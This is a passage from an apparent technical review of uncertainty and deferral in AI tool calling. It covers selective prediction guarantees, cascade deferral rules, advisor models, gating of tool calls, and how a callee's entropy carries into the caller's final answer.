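| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

On an easier benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 98.3% coverage with a target error rate of 10%. Across all four judges and three benchmarks, the average error rate at that target was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Accepting every MT-Bench judgement with a raw confidence of 90% or more gave error rates of 18% to 25%.

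*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), by the same researchers, adds a check between accepting and abstaining. A model judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. At a 20% error limit, one model accepted about 45% of its verdicts on trivia questions without searching. The guarantee holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The standard version instead tries many pairs and picks the one with the highest coverage, which may have done well only by chance, so the researchers also report a stricter version that corrects for this selection.

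Lee and colleagues avoid much of this problem by testing only 23 rules, such as accepting an answer when three new solutions all agree with it. Without selection, 4.3% of the answers were wrong. With a 1.5% error limit, the chosen rules accepted 76.1% of answers on average and met the limit in all 15 test splits. With a 0.5% limit, the method found an acceptable rule in only five splits. The author model's own confidence ranked answers better than chance but produced no acceptable rule at any limit.

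The five models in that test attempted the same 500 problems, so their answers were not independent, and the true margins are wider than the formula gives. *CASEL* addresses a similar problem in agents, where one early mistake can affect many later steps, by using only one labelled record from each run. A log of 50 runs with 20 steps each then provides 50 records instead of 1,000.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives an even weaker guarantee, which holds only as the labelled set grows very large. All of these guarantees, like conformal prediction's, apply to an average, so an operator who needs one for children's X-rays has to label enough of them.

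### Equal risk, different action

Chow's rule compares the probability of an error with a fixed cost of checking. Lin and colleagues argue that for agents, even a perfectly calibrated risk doesn't settle the choice of action. What matters is the intervention advantage, the difference between the expected outcome if the caller intervenes and the expected outcome if it carries on:

*A* = E[*U* | intervene] − E[*U* | continue],

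where *U* measures how good the outcome is. Two situations with the same risk can have different values of *A*. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, for example, but sending an email to the wrong person may not be.

Chow's rule can accommodate the email by assigning that error a higher loss. It works less well when the check catches a larger share of errors in some cases than in others. Suppose a classifier is 85% likely to be right on each of two X-rays. One is badly blurred, and a second reader would catch 10% of the errors. The other is sharp but hard to interpret without the patient's history, and a reader who has that history would catch 80%. If an error carries a loss of 10, the second reading reduces the expected loss by 0.15 for the blurred image and by 1.2 for the sharp one. If the reading itself adds a loss of 1, the caller should request it only for the sharp image.

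Lin and colleagues take the argument from *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often this matters. The experiment used ALFWorld, a text version of simulated household tasks, because it can replay an agent's run to the same point several times. From each point, the researchers tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program and quitting. Where a trained predictor put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of points and quitting was best at 48%. These two groups of points were mixed together along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them.

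Recalibration reduced the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it. The researchers then trained the same type of predictor, with the same inputs, to predict the result of handing over instead of the risk of failure. The average shortfall from the best available action fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over when called. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks, and the agents' success rate was 45%. A controller based on the risk of failure handed over 48%, with a success rate of 37%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%.

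The effect was much smaller on a set of simulated science tasks, and smaller still on arithmetic and question answering, where the only intervention was for the same model to verify its answer. In the live test, the better controller scored only slightly higher overall than a policy of quitting every task immediately, because each failure subtracted as much from the score as a success added. If an intervention always succeeds and carries a fixed penalty, the caller can decide whether to intervene from the risk of failure alone, as in the original example with a perfect check.

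Learning the intervention advantage also requires outcomes for actions that the caller did not take. A simulator can provide these by replaying a run with a different action, which is impossible with a hospital patient. If a check leaves the case unchanged, as a second reading of an X-ray does, an operator can get the missing outcomes by running the check on a random sample of answers, including confident ones, and recording which errors it catches.

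### Which errors each check can catch

The share of errors a check catches depends on what caused them, so a caller can often estimate the check's value better by considering how the answer might be wrong than by relying on the check's average record.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the call | Temporary faults and random slips | Mistakes the callee makes every time |
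| Deterministic test | Answers that break a known rule | Wrong answers that satisfy the rule |
| Second source | Errors the two sources don't share | Errors from a shared input or shared training data |
| Expert | Errors that show up with more knowledge or context | Errors on cases where experts disagree |
| User | A misunderstood request or a missing fact | Errors the user can't recognise |

Lin and colleagues also match responses to sources of uncertainty. They suggest asking the user when a request is ambiguous, and retrieving information or deferring when the model lacks knowledge. For an unreliable tool, they suggest verifying its output, repeating the query or seeking outside evidence. Repeating the query makes sense for a language model that samples its answers, but not for a fixed classifier.

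A deterministic test can be worth running even if it catches few errors, because it costs so little. In the running example, a test that catches 5% of errors is worth 0.075 at 85% confidence, so it is worth running if it costs 0.01. One example is Dip and colleagues' test of whether two counts add up to the total. It can show that a count is wrong but not what the right count is, so the caller may still need to run another check or abstain.

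A second source is most useful when it has different information from the first. For example, a different kind of scan usually provides more independent evidence than a second classifier reading the same X-ray.

People are often the most expensive check, and like a learned tool, they may do worse than their average record implies when they receive only hard cases. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each comparison in a sample of chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of people chose the majority answer on the comparisons that their method accepted, compared with 82% on those where it abstained.

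## When should a case pass from one model to another?

Besides checking an answer or abstaining, a caller can pass the case to another model, which is called deferral. A cascade does this by rule, using a sequence of models usually ordered from cheapest to most expensive to run. Each model either answers or defers to the next.

In a cascade, the cheapest model goes first and returns an answer with a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the cascade returns that answer. Otherwise it passes the case to the next model, which has its own threshold. If the case reaches the last model, the cascade returns that model's answer regardless of its confidence.

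Tool calls can form a cascade in two ways. The caller can be the first model, answering alone when it is confident and calling a tool when it is unsure. It can also run a cascade of callees, for example by sending an X-ray to a small classifier, then to a large one only if the small one's score is low. In the second case, the caller relies on the callees' confidence scores, which may need correcting.

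### The best rule compares both models

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for a cascade of two models. They count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and each deferral as a loss of *c*. If the first model is right on case *x* with probability *p*₁(*x*) and the second with probability *p*₂(*x*), keeping the case loses 1 − *p*₁(*x*) on average, and passing it on loses 1 − *p*₂(*x*) + *c*. The cascade should therefore defer when

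*p*₂(*x*) − *p*₁(*x*) > *c*.

An operator who can defer only a fixed share of cases should use the same rule, with *c* set so that the rule defers that share.

Suppose deferral costs 0.05 and the first model is 60% sure of its answer in two cases.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| First model is right | 60% | 60% |
| Second model is right | 95% | 62% |
| Gain in accuracy from deferring | 0.35 | 0.02 |
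| Gain minus the cost of 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.03 |

Only case A should be passed on. Case B might be a blurred image that is hard for any model. Most cascades use only the first model's confidence, which is the same in both cases, so they pass on both or neither. Passing on both gives a total net gain of 0.27, compared with 0.30 for passing on only A.

The first model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if the second model is equally reliable on every case. If the second model is right 90% of the time and deferring carries a penalty of 0.05, the cascade should defer whenever the first model is less than 85% sure. If the second model is always right, this becomes Chow's rule. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) assumes equal reliability across cases in its basic rule for a junior agent that can hand a query to a senior one.

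Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that deferring by confidence works as well as the best rule if ranking cases by *p*₁, the first model's chance of being right, gives the same order as ranking them by *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₂ is the second model's chance. The second model may find the same cases hard, provided its accuracy falls more slowly than the first model's. For example, suppose the first model is right 80% of the time on easier cases and 50% on harder ones, while the second is right 90% and 80% of the time. Deferring then gains 10 points on the easier cases and 30 on the harder ones, so the least confident cases should be passed on first. If the first model's accuracies are instead 70% and 40%, and the second's are 95% and 45%, the gains are 25 and 5 points, and a cascade that defers its least confident cases first would start with those that gain least.

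### Specialists, noisy labels and distribution shift

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence is a poor guide, and tested each on image classifiers.

In the specialist test, a small network trained on all of ImageNet's categories went first. The second network was larger and was trained on every dog image and a varying share of the other images. When that share was 100%, using the first network's confidence alone worked about as well as a rule that compared both networks' confidences. When it was 4% or 2%, the comparison did clearly better, because the first network's confidence didn't indicate which images the dog specialist could handle. The comparison requires running the second network on every image, which a cascade is meant to avoid, so it shows only how much there is to gain.

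Noisy labels create cases that no model can reliably get right. The researchers assigned random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. The first network had low confidence on those categories, so the confidence rule passed the images on, but the second network could also only guess. A medical caller could similarly waste calls on X-rays whose correct reading experts dispute.

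To test distribution shift, both networks trained on data in which some categories had 500 images each and the rest had 50, and were then tested on the same number of images from every category. The larger network did better on the rare categories, so a good rule would have passed those images to it. But the first network's confidence still reflected the training mix, which made it unreliable on those images.

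### Learning when to defer

An operator can train a deferral rule that estimates the gain without running the second model. Jitkrittum and colleagues ran both models on labelled cases and marked each case +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. Over many cases like A, these marks average 0.35. A small network then learned to predict the mark from the first model's probabilities, and the cascade deferred when the prediction exceeded *c*.

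Learned rules beat plain confidence in all three situations, though only slightly when the second model was a generalist. They can also overfit. When the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict, and a learned rule that did well on its training cases did badly on new ones. If nothing in the first model's output helps predict the second model's mistakes, a learned rule can at best treat the second model as equally reliable on every case, which is the same as using confidence alone.

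In a related field, learning to defer, researchers often train the first model and the deferral rule together, and the "expert" that receives the deferred cases may be a person. Joint training lets the first model specialize in cases the expert handles badly, but it requires retraining the first model, which an operator who rents a model usually can't do.

### What language-model cascades save

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied cascades to commercial language models, whose prices then differed by up to a factor of 100. The system learned which models to query for which questions. It matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost.

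How much a cascade saves depends on the price gap between its models and how often it defers. If the models cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per case and the cascade defers a share *d* of cases, the average cost is *c*₁ + *d* × *c*₂. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which defers unless the first model's conformal set contains exactly one answer, gives an example with prices of 1 and 2.7. If 20% of cases are deferred, the average cost is 1.54, which is 43% less than always using the stronger model. At those prices, a cascade that defers more than 63% of cases costs more than the stronger model alone, because every deferred case runs both models.

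*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) points out that a cascade's accuracy depends on how both models do on the deferred cases. Suppose the first model is right on 80% of all cases and the second on 90%. The cascade defers 30% of cases, and on those the first model is right 50% of the time and the second 70%. The cascade's accuracy is then 0.80 + 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 86%. An operator who expected the second model to stay 90% accurate on these harder cases would have predicted 92%.

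*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested three cascades that scored student work, each pairing a small model with a large one from the same developer. The last column shows the change in agreement (kappa) relative to using the large model for everything.

| Cascade | Cost saved | Change in kappa (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 49% | −0.007 (−0.020 to +0.005) |
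| Claude | 76% | −0.017 (−0.039 to +0.005) |
| Gemini | 81% | −0.026 (−0.042 to −0.010) |

The Gemini cascade saved the most but clearly lost quality, which the paper attributes to the small model's poorly calibrated confidence.

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) ran a broader comparison with eight models, five benchmarks and nine scores for deciding when to defer. At equal budgets, cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points on average.

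Bouchard also tested Jitkrittum and colleagues' idea of predicting the gain. The table shows how many percentage points a cascade of up to two models added when using three of the scores. The untrained score measures how concentrated the model's word probabilities were. The two trained scores use the same information about the question and answer but predict different things.

| Benchmark | Untrained confidence | Trained to predict whether the current model is right | Trained to predict the gain from the next model |
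|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Predicting the gain worked better than predicting correctness on four benchmarks and equally well on the fifth. Plain confidence still did best on two of the five, which is unsurprising because the models in this pool are all generalists.

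A score can separate the first model's right and wrong answers very well and still be a poor guide to which cases to defer. Bouchard simulated scores that did this with an AUROC of 0.9. On the mathematics problems, deferring by a score that reflected only the first model's own mistakes beat deferring at random by 3.9 points on average. Deferring by a score with the same AUROC that mostly reflected how hard a problem was for all the models did 1.1 points worse than random, because it sent the next model problems that it also got wrong.

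### Asking for advice partway through a task

An agent can also call a stronger model in the middle of a task, keep control and use the reply as advice. Anthropic sells this as a tool. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2.7 percentage points more programming tasks when it could consult Opus 4.6, at 11.9% lower cost per task. Sonnet used extended reasoning when it worked alone but not when it had an advisor, which could account for some of the saving. With an advisor, the smaller Haiku model's score on a web research benchmark rose from 19.7% to 41.2%, still well below Sonnet alone. The documentation for Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes it as a weaker fit for single questions, where there is nothing to plan, and for work in which every turn needs the stronger model.

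With Anthropic's tool, the weaker model decides when to consult the stronger one. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) gives that decision to a separate controller, ARIA, which can consult the stronger model before each step, when progress stalls and just before the final answer. ARIA's decision depends only on how far the task has gone, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the weaker model has already had advice. It does not use the weaker model's confidence. The three factors combine into 24 possible situations. In training, ARIA learned whether consulting worked better in each one, using a score that rewarded task success and subtracted a penalty for every consultation.

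The weaker model was Gemini 3 Flash and the stronger one Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the cost of the test, and includes FrugalGPT's method with the same two models.

| | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | τ²-bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 18.0%, $11.5 | 21.3%, $9.8 | 72.5%, $5.1 |
| FrugalGPT | 31.3%, $22.6 | 22.0%, $11.1 | 78.3%, $7.0 |
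| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.1 | 34.6%, $24.9 | 93.3%, $7.8 |
| Stronger model alone | 62.0%, $45.9 | 51.3%, $61.0 | 98.3%, $22.5 |

On the programming tasks, FrugalGPT did about as well as assigning tasks to the two models at random, which would solve about 32% of them at the same cost. ARIA did much better, and it also beat a version that asked for about as much advice at random moments, so the timing evidently mattered. Each test set had only 40 or 50 tasks.

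Sowietzki and colleagues give the same reason as Jitkrittum and colleagues for not relying on uncertainty alone. An agent may recover without help when it is unsure and need help when it is confident.

### Calling a tool only when unsure

In a cascade that starts with the caller, the second stage is often a search engine or another tool instead of a stronger model. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024) built an early example in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*. The caller first answers from memory. The system then measures the caller's uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in the answer, or from how often nine further attempts give a different answer. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the caller searches Wikipedia or Google. If its uncertainty is still high after the search, it can refer the question to a person.

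The table shows accuracy and the number of tool calls without help from a person, using the word probabilities to measure uncertainty.

| Model and benchmark | No tool | Tool for every question | Tool only when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 34.8% | 32.0% (2,114 calls) | 38.2% (403 calls) |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 57.6% | 55.5% (709 calls) | 65.5% (134 calls) |
| ChatGPT, MMLU | 69.0% | 55.8% (1,824 calls) | 69.8% (662 calls) |
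| LLaMA2-70B, MMLU | 64.7% | 30.7% (2,808 calls) | 56.7% (1,354 calls) |

ChatGPT did better with far fewer calls. In the last row, LLaMA2-70B did worse when it called the tool on questions it was unsure about than when it had no tool. It often failed to reach any answer after it started searching, so searching on those questions was less accurate than using its own guess. When the system used the model's original answer whenever a search produced none, accuracy rose to 69.8%.

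The threshold could not have prevented this, because it contains no information about the tool. Han and colleagues set it from the caller's uncertainty on questions the caller had answered correctly without help, so it would be the same for an excellent search engine and a useless one. These models are now old, but the problem applies to any trigger based only on the caller's uncertainty.

Training can also make a model's certainty a worse guide to when it should pass a case on. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose between answering, calling a tool, asking the user and admitting that it cannot help. They measured its certainty by perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words it writes. Before training, the perplexities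 of its right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded right decisions, raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.5%, but it also made the model confident in many of its wrong decisions, which raised the overlap to 70.2%.

The TRUST method makes the reward depend on the model's certainty. For each training question, the model writes several responses. TRUST calculates *m*, the average perplexity of the wrong decisions minus that of the right ones, and multiplies the reward for choosing an action by 1/(1 + e^(−*m*/0.1)). This factor is 0.73 if the wrong decisions' average perplexity is 0.1 higher than the right ones', and 0.27 if it is 0.1 lower. Accuracy rose to 80.8% with an overlap of 35.3%.

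Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, TRUST cut the rate of unjustified direct answers from 24.8% to 5.1% but raised the rate of unsupported tool calls from 5.7% to 17.8%. It also trains only the choice of action. It rewards the model for calling a suitable tool, regardless of how often that tool is right.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate the need for a tool from its utility. A caller needs help if its own answer would be poor, which depends only on the caller and the task. Utility is the difference the call makes to the final answer, so it also depends on the tool. They had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 subjects, including people and places, with and without web search. Search improved 44% of the descriptions that needed help and made 32% of the others worse.

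On the same task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself whether to search. Choosing the better of the first two results for each description would have given 0.94, but no caller could reliably reach that figure, because the choice relies on hindsight and the two attempts differ partly by chance.

Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the open models' internal activations. The classifiers predicted need more accurately than most models' own statements did, but they did not predict utility reliably. A caller's activations contain information about its own knowledge, which helps to estimate *p*₁, but much less information about what the tool will return.

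### When the callee has different skills

Cascade research mostly assumes that the later model is a stronger version of the earlier one, but many callees are not. An X-ray classifier, for example, may read X-rays better than the caller even though it cannot hold a conversation. To decide whether to call such a model, the caller has to weigh its own doubt against the callee's record on similar cases. In the first section's example, a caller that knew the X-ray was a child's should have answered alone, because its own 60% accuracy, if that figure holds for children, is higher than the classifier's 55%.

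In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of decision with six visual tools, including a text reader, an object detector and a depth estimator. They asked the caller, Qwen3-VL-30B, for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The remaining calls did not change whether the answer was right.

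They define the value of a call as the gain in the probability of a right final answer, like the intervention advantage in the previous section. This suits tools better than *p*₂ − *p*₁, because a detector that returns a box has not answered the user's question and so has no *p*₂. A real run shows the outcome either with the call or without it, so as a substitute they train a simple classifier, or gate, to recognise calls that turned a wrong answer into a right one in runs that ended correctly.

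| Who decides on each call | Accuracy | Token cost | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller, as usual | 70.8% | 100% | 2.73 |
| The caller, asked whether the call is worthwhile | 60.0% | 126% | 5.88 |
| A gate that considers only which tool it is | 72.1% | 75% | 1.34 |
| The full gate, which also reads the conversation | 72.5% | 67% | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit came from knowing which tool the caller wanted to use. The gate's scores were only weakly related to the probability the caller already assigned to the right answer (a correlation of −0.19), so the gate was doing more than detecting the caller's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues had trained it on runs from the same benchmarks. When they trained it on other data, the saving remained but accuracy rose only to 71.2%.

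A model with different skills can be worth calling even if it is less accurate overall. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) put the most accurate of three judges first and passed the cases that judge was least confident about to the others. For three types of false statement, accuracy was highest when the first judge handed over 20% to 30% of cases. For another type, handing over cases lowered accuracy at every rate. The paper chose the best rates using the same data it used to measure accuracy, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

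In a cascade, the second model's answer replaces the first, but a model that calls another as a tool can keep its own answer. Suppose the callee's 62% accuracy in case B is an average of 74% on the half of questions where it returns a high score and 50% on the half where it returns a low one. The caller alone is right 60% of the time in both halves. If it adopts the callee's answer only when the score is high, its accuracy is (74% + 60%)/2 = 67%. The gain is 7 points instead of 2, so the call is now worth its cost of 0.05.

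That gain disappears if the caller adopts every reply, as Wang and Vemuri's caller almost always did. Even a warning may not be enough to prevent this. Liu and colleagues showed their caller pictures of objects with a false report that a detector had found nothing. The caller gave an average probability of 14% that the object was visible, compared with 99% after a true report. A prompt to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised the average after a false report only to 46%. A caller that cannot disregard bad replies should therefore skip some calls that would be worthwhile for a caller that can.

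## How does the callee's uncertainty carry into the final answer?

The caller's final answer, which is usually all the user sees, can be wrong because the callee made a mistake or because the caller misused a correct reply. In *Tools in the Loop*, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy combine the uncertainty from both sources into a single entropy measure. Their method works fairly well for a single call to a callee with well-calibrated probabilities. It understates the uncertainty when the callee assigns high probability to a wrong answer, and it is harder to apply when an agent makes many calls.

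### Adding the two entropies

The method describes one call with four variables: the question *x*, the caller's request *i*, the callee's output *o* and the final answer *ŷ*. It assumes that the callee sees only the request, and that the request affects the final answer only through the output. The joint probability is then

P(*i*, *o*, *ŷ* | *x*) = P(*i* | *x*) × P(*o* | *i*) × P(*ŷ* | *o*, *x*).

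Entropies add along a chain like this, so the entropy of all three variables together is H(*i* | *x*) + H(*o* | *i*) + H(*ŷ* | *o*, *x*). To get the entropy of the answer alone, subtract whatever uncertainty about the request and the output would remain after seeing the answer:

Let *x* be the user's query, *i* the input the caller sends to the callee, *o* the callee's output, and *ŷ* the final answer. If *o* depends only on *i*, and *ŷ* depends only on *o* and *x*, then the uncertainty in the final answer is H(*ŷ* | *x*) = H(*ŷ* | *o*, *x*) + H(*o* | *i*) + H(*i* | *x*) − H(*o* | *i*, *x*, *ŷ*) − H(*i* | *x*, *ŷ*). The callee's uncertainty is H(*o* | *i*), and the other two positive terms are the caller's uncertainty in choosing the answer and the callee's input. The subtracted terms remove variation in *i* and *o* that remains once the answer is known, because that variation doesn't add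 to uncertainty about the answer.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy write the fourth term as H(*o* | *i*, *ŷ*), but their independence assumption does not justify leaving out the question, *x*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given everything else is proportional to P(*ŷ* | *o*, *x*) × P(*o* | *i*), which still depends on *x*. In one of their test questions, patients with diabetes receive treatment 1 and other patients receive treatment 2. Someone who sees the answer "treatment 1" can infer that the callee reported diabetes only if they know the question, because another question could assign the treatments the other way round.

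The last two terms are hard to estimate in any case, so the method has a shortcut, the strong tool approximation. It applies when the question is very hard without the callee's output and almost obvious with it, and when the output is easy to infer from the answer. The fourth term is then close to zero. If the question also determines what to ask the callee, the answer reveals little more about the request, so the third and fifth terms roughly cancel. This leaves

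H(*ŷ* | *x*) ≈ H(*ŷ* | *o*, *x*) + H(*o* | *i*),

the entropy of the caller's answer given the output, plus the entropy of the callee. "Strong" refers to how much the answer depends on the tool, not to how accurate the tool is. An operator can estimate the caller's part by sampling several answers to the same output and grouping those that mean the same thing.

### How far off is the sum?

Suppose a callee gives label A a probability of 0.9 and label B 0.1, and the caller's answer follows the callee's label 98% of the time. The callee's entropy is 0.325 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) and the caller's entropy, given the callee's label, is 0.098 nats, for a sum of 0.42. The final answer is A with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884, so its exact entropy is 0.36 nats, and the approximation overstates it by 0.06. This difference is the fourth term, the uncertainty that remains about the callee's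 label once the final answer is known.

The error can be much larger when the caller relies less on the callee.

| Callee's probability for A | Caller's behaviour | Sum | Exact entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Always follows the label | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | Follows the label 98% of the time | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | Follows the label 90% of the time | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | Answers A 98% of the time, whatever the label | 0.42 | 0.10 |

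The third sum can't be an entropy, because the entropy of two outcomes is at most 0.69 nats. In the last row, the caller's answer doesn't depend on the callee's output, so the sum includes the callee's uncertainty even though it has no effect on the answer.

The sum can also be too low. Suppose a question could refer to either of two patients, and the caller picks one at random. The callee is certain that one has diabetes and the other does not. Both terms of the sum are zero, but the final answer is equally likely to be yes or no, with an entropy of 0.69. This could matter for subagents, because a caller can phrase a request to a language model in many ways that lead to different replies.

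The derivation treats the callee's output as a random draw from its probabilities. Most classifiers instead return their top label every time, so a score of 0.9 describes uncertainty about whether that label is correct, not about which label the classifier will return. The two-label example gives the same number in either case. If the 0.9 is calibrated and the caller's departures from the label are unrelated to the truth, the final answer is right with probability 0.884, and the exact entropy of 0.36 measures the uncertainty about whether it is right.

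### Flowers, diabetes and retrieved documents

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the approximation on questions built from two classic datasets, one on iris species and one on diabetes. They generated 150 new data points for each and used GPT-4o to turn them into short problems, such as which of two people would want a flower with given measurements. The caller had to extract the measurements, send them to a classifier and use its label to answer. The researchers replaced the class names with neutral identifiers so that the caller could not rely on its own knowledge.

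A third test used yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, with a document retriever as the callee. The retriever converted the similarity scores of the five closest documents into probabilities and used them to draw one document at random. For half of the questions, the collection lacked the passage with the answer.

The table shows each measure's AUROC for separating right final answers from wrong ones. The combined measure is the sum of the other two.

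| Test and caller | Combined | Callee's entropy alone | Final answer's entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, Llama-3-8B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.615 |
| Iris, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.752 | 0.692 | 0.642 |
| Iris, Mistral-7B | 0.786 | 0.753 | 0.667 |
| Diabetes, Llama-3-8B | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.663 |
| Diabetes, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| Diabetes, Mistral-7B | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.516 |
| Retrieval, Llama-3-8B | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.570 |
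| Retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675 | 0.635 | 0.662 |
| Retrieval, Mistral-7B | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.502 |

The combined measure did best in every row, but its average lead over the callee's entropy alone was only 0.04. The iris and diabetes results rest on 120 questions each, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. On the retrieval questions, Mistral did better still (0.711) with a version of the final answer's entropy that does not group answers by meaning. The clearest result is that the final answer's entropy is a poor guide by itself, because a caller can turn a doubtful label into a very firm answer.

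The full formula did worse than the approximation in all six iris and diabetes comparisons. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the extra terms from a few samples. The missing question, *x*, may also have contributed, because the models they describe for estimating the callee's output take only the request and the answer as inputs.

The callee in the iris and diabetes tests was a lookup table with uncertainty added by design, not a trained classifier. For half of the questions it picked a class at random and reported equal probabilities, and for the other half it gave a high probability to the correct class. Its entropy was therefore designed to reflect how likely it was to be right. If this callee were always right on the second half and the caller always followed its label, the callee's entropy alone would have an AUROC of about 0.88 on the iris questions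 and 0.83 on the diabetes questions. The experiment shows that a caller's answers can preserve a reliable uncertainty signal, but it does not test whether trained classifiers provide one.

### A confidently wrong callee

Suppose the callee gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label, and the caller again follows it 98% of the time, about the rate in Wang and Vemuri's experiment. The callee's entropy is 0.06 and the sum is 0.15, well below the 0.42 for a calibrated 0.9. A system that ranks answers by this sum would rate the wrong answer as safer. The caller's term does not correct this, because it measures how uncertain the caller's answer is given the label, not whether the label is true. It would rise only if the caller followed the label less consistently.

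Systematic overconfidence causes a related problem. Suppose a callee reports 0.95 on two-label questions but is right only 55% of the time, as might happen to a satellite classifier under heavy cloud. Its reported entropy is 0.20, but a calibrated probability would give 0.69. Recalibration on similar cases would correct this on average. Recalibration matters more here than when the callee's scores only have to rank its own answers, because adding the two entropies treats them as being on a common scale. An overconfident callee therefore contributes too little to the sum, even if it ranks its own answers well.

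### Fifty calls in a row

Agents often make dozens of calls before they answer. If every step has to succeed, and each does so independently 99% of the time, a run of 50 steps succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5% of the time. To reach 90%, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time. Small calibration errors also compound. If the reported success rate is 99% per step but the true rate is 97%, the run succeeds only 22% of the time.

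The strong tool approximation does not extend easily to such runs. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expect it to degrade over several rounds of calls as early errors accumulate. The terms it leaves out also add up. Fifty yes-or-no calls, each with 99% probability on one answer, have a total entropy of 2.8 nats, about four times the maximum for a yes-or-no final answer. The probability that the run succeeds is simpler to work with.

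That probability can be written exactly as a product, without assuming independence. If *λ*ₜ is the chance that step *t* fails given that every earlier step succeeded, then

*R* = (1 − *λ*₁)(1 − *λ*₂) … (1 − *λ*ₜ)

for a run of *t* steps. The difficulty is that an agent's confidence at a step is usually not conditional on a clean record. The agent may have made an earlier mistake without noticing, and its confidence then covers both situations. The formula also assumes that no later step can repair a failure, so it is too pessimistic for agents that retry.

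### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues prove with an example that confidence can be perfectly calibrated at each step and still be wrong for the run as a whole. An agent takes two steps, and a single flip of a fair coin determines the result of both. The agent correctly reports 50% confidence at each step, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the run. But the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails, even though the step confidences are the same in both cases.

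For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two calls are each right 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of runs when their errors are independent and in 85.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Errors are likely to be positively correlated when one call's output becomes the next call's input, as in EviAgent, where the retriever searches by the classifier's label.

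The effect grows over a long run. Let *p* be a step's overall success rate, *q* its success rate after a clean record, *R* the chance of a clean record, and *ρ* the correlation between the step's success and a clean record. Then

*q* − *p* = *ρ* √(*p*(1 − *p*)) √((1 − *R*)/*R*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.1, *q* is 0.91 when 90% of runs have had no errors so far, but 0.96 when only 20% have. Multiplying the overall success rates therefore underestimates the reliability of a long run. Overconfidence at individual steps raises the estimate, so a product of reported confidences can be too high or too low.

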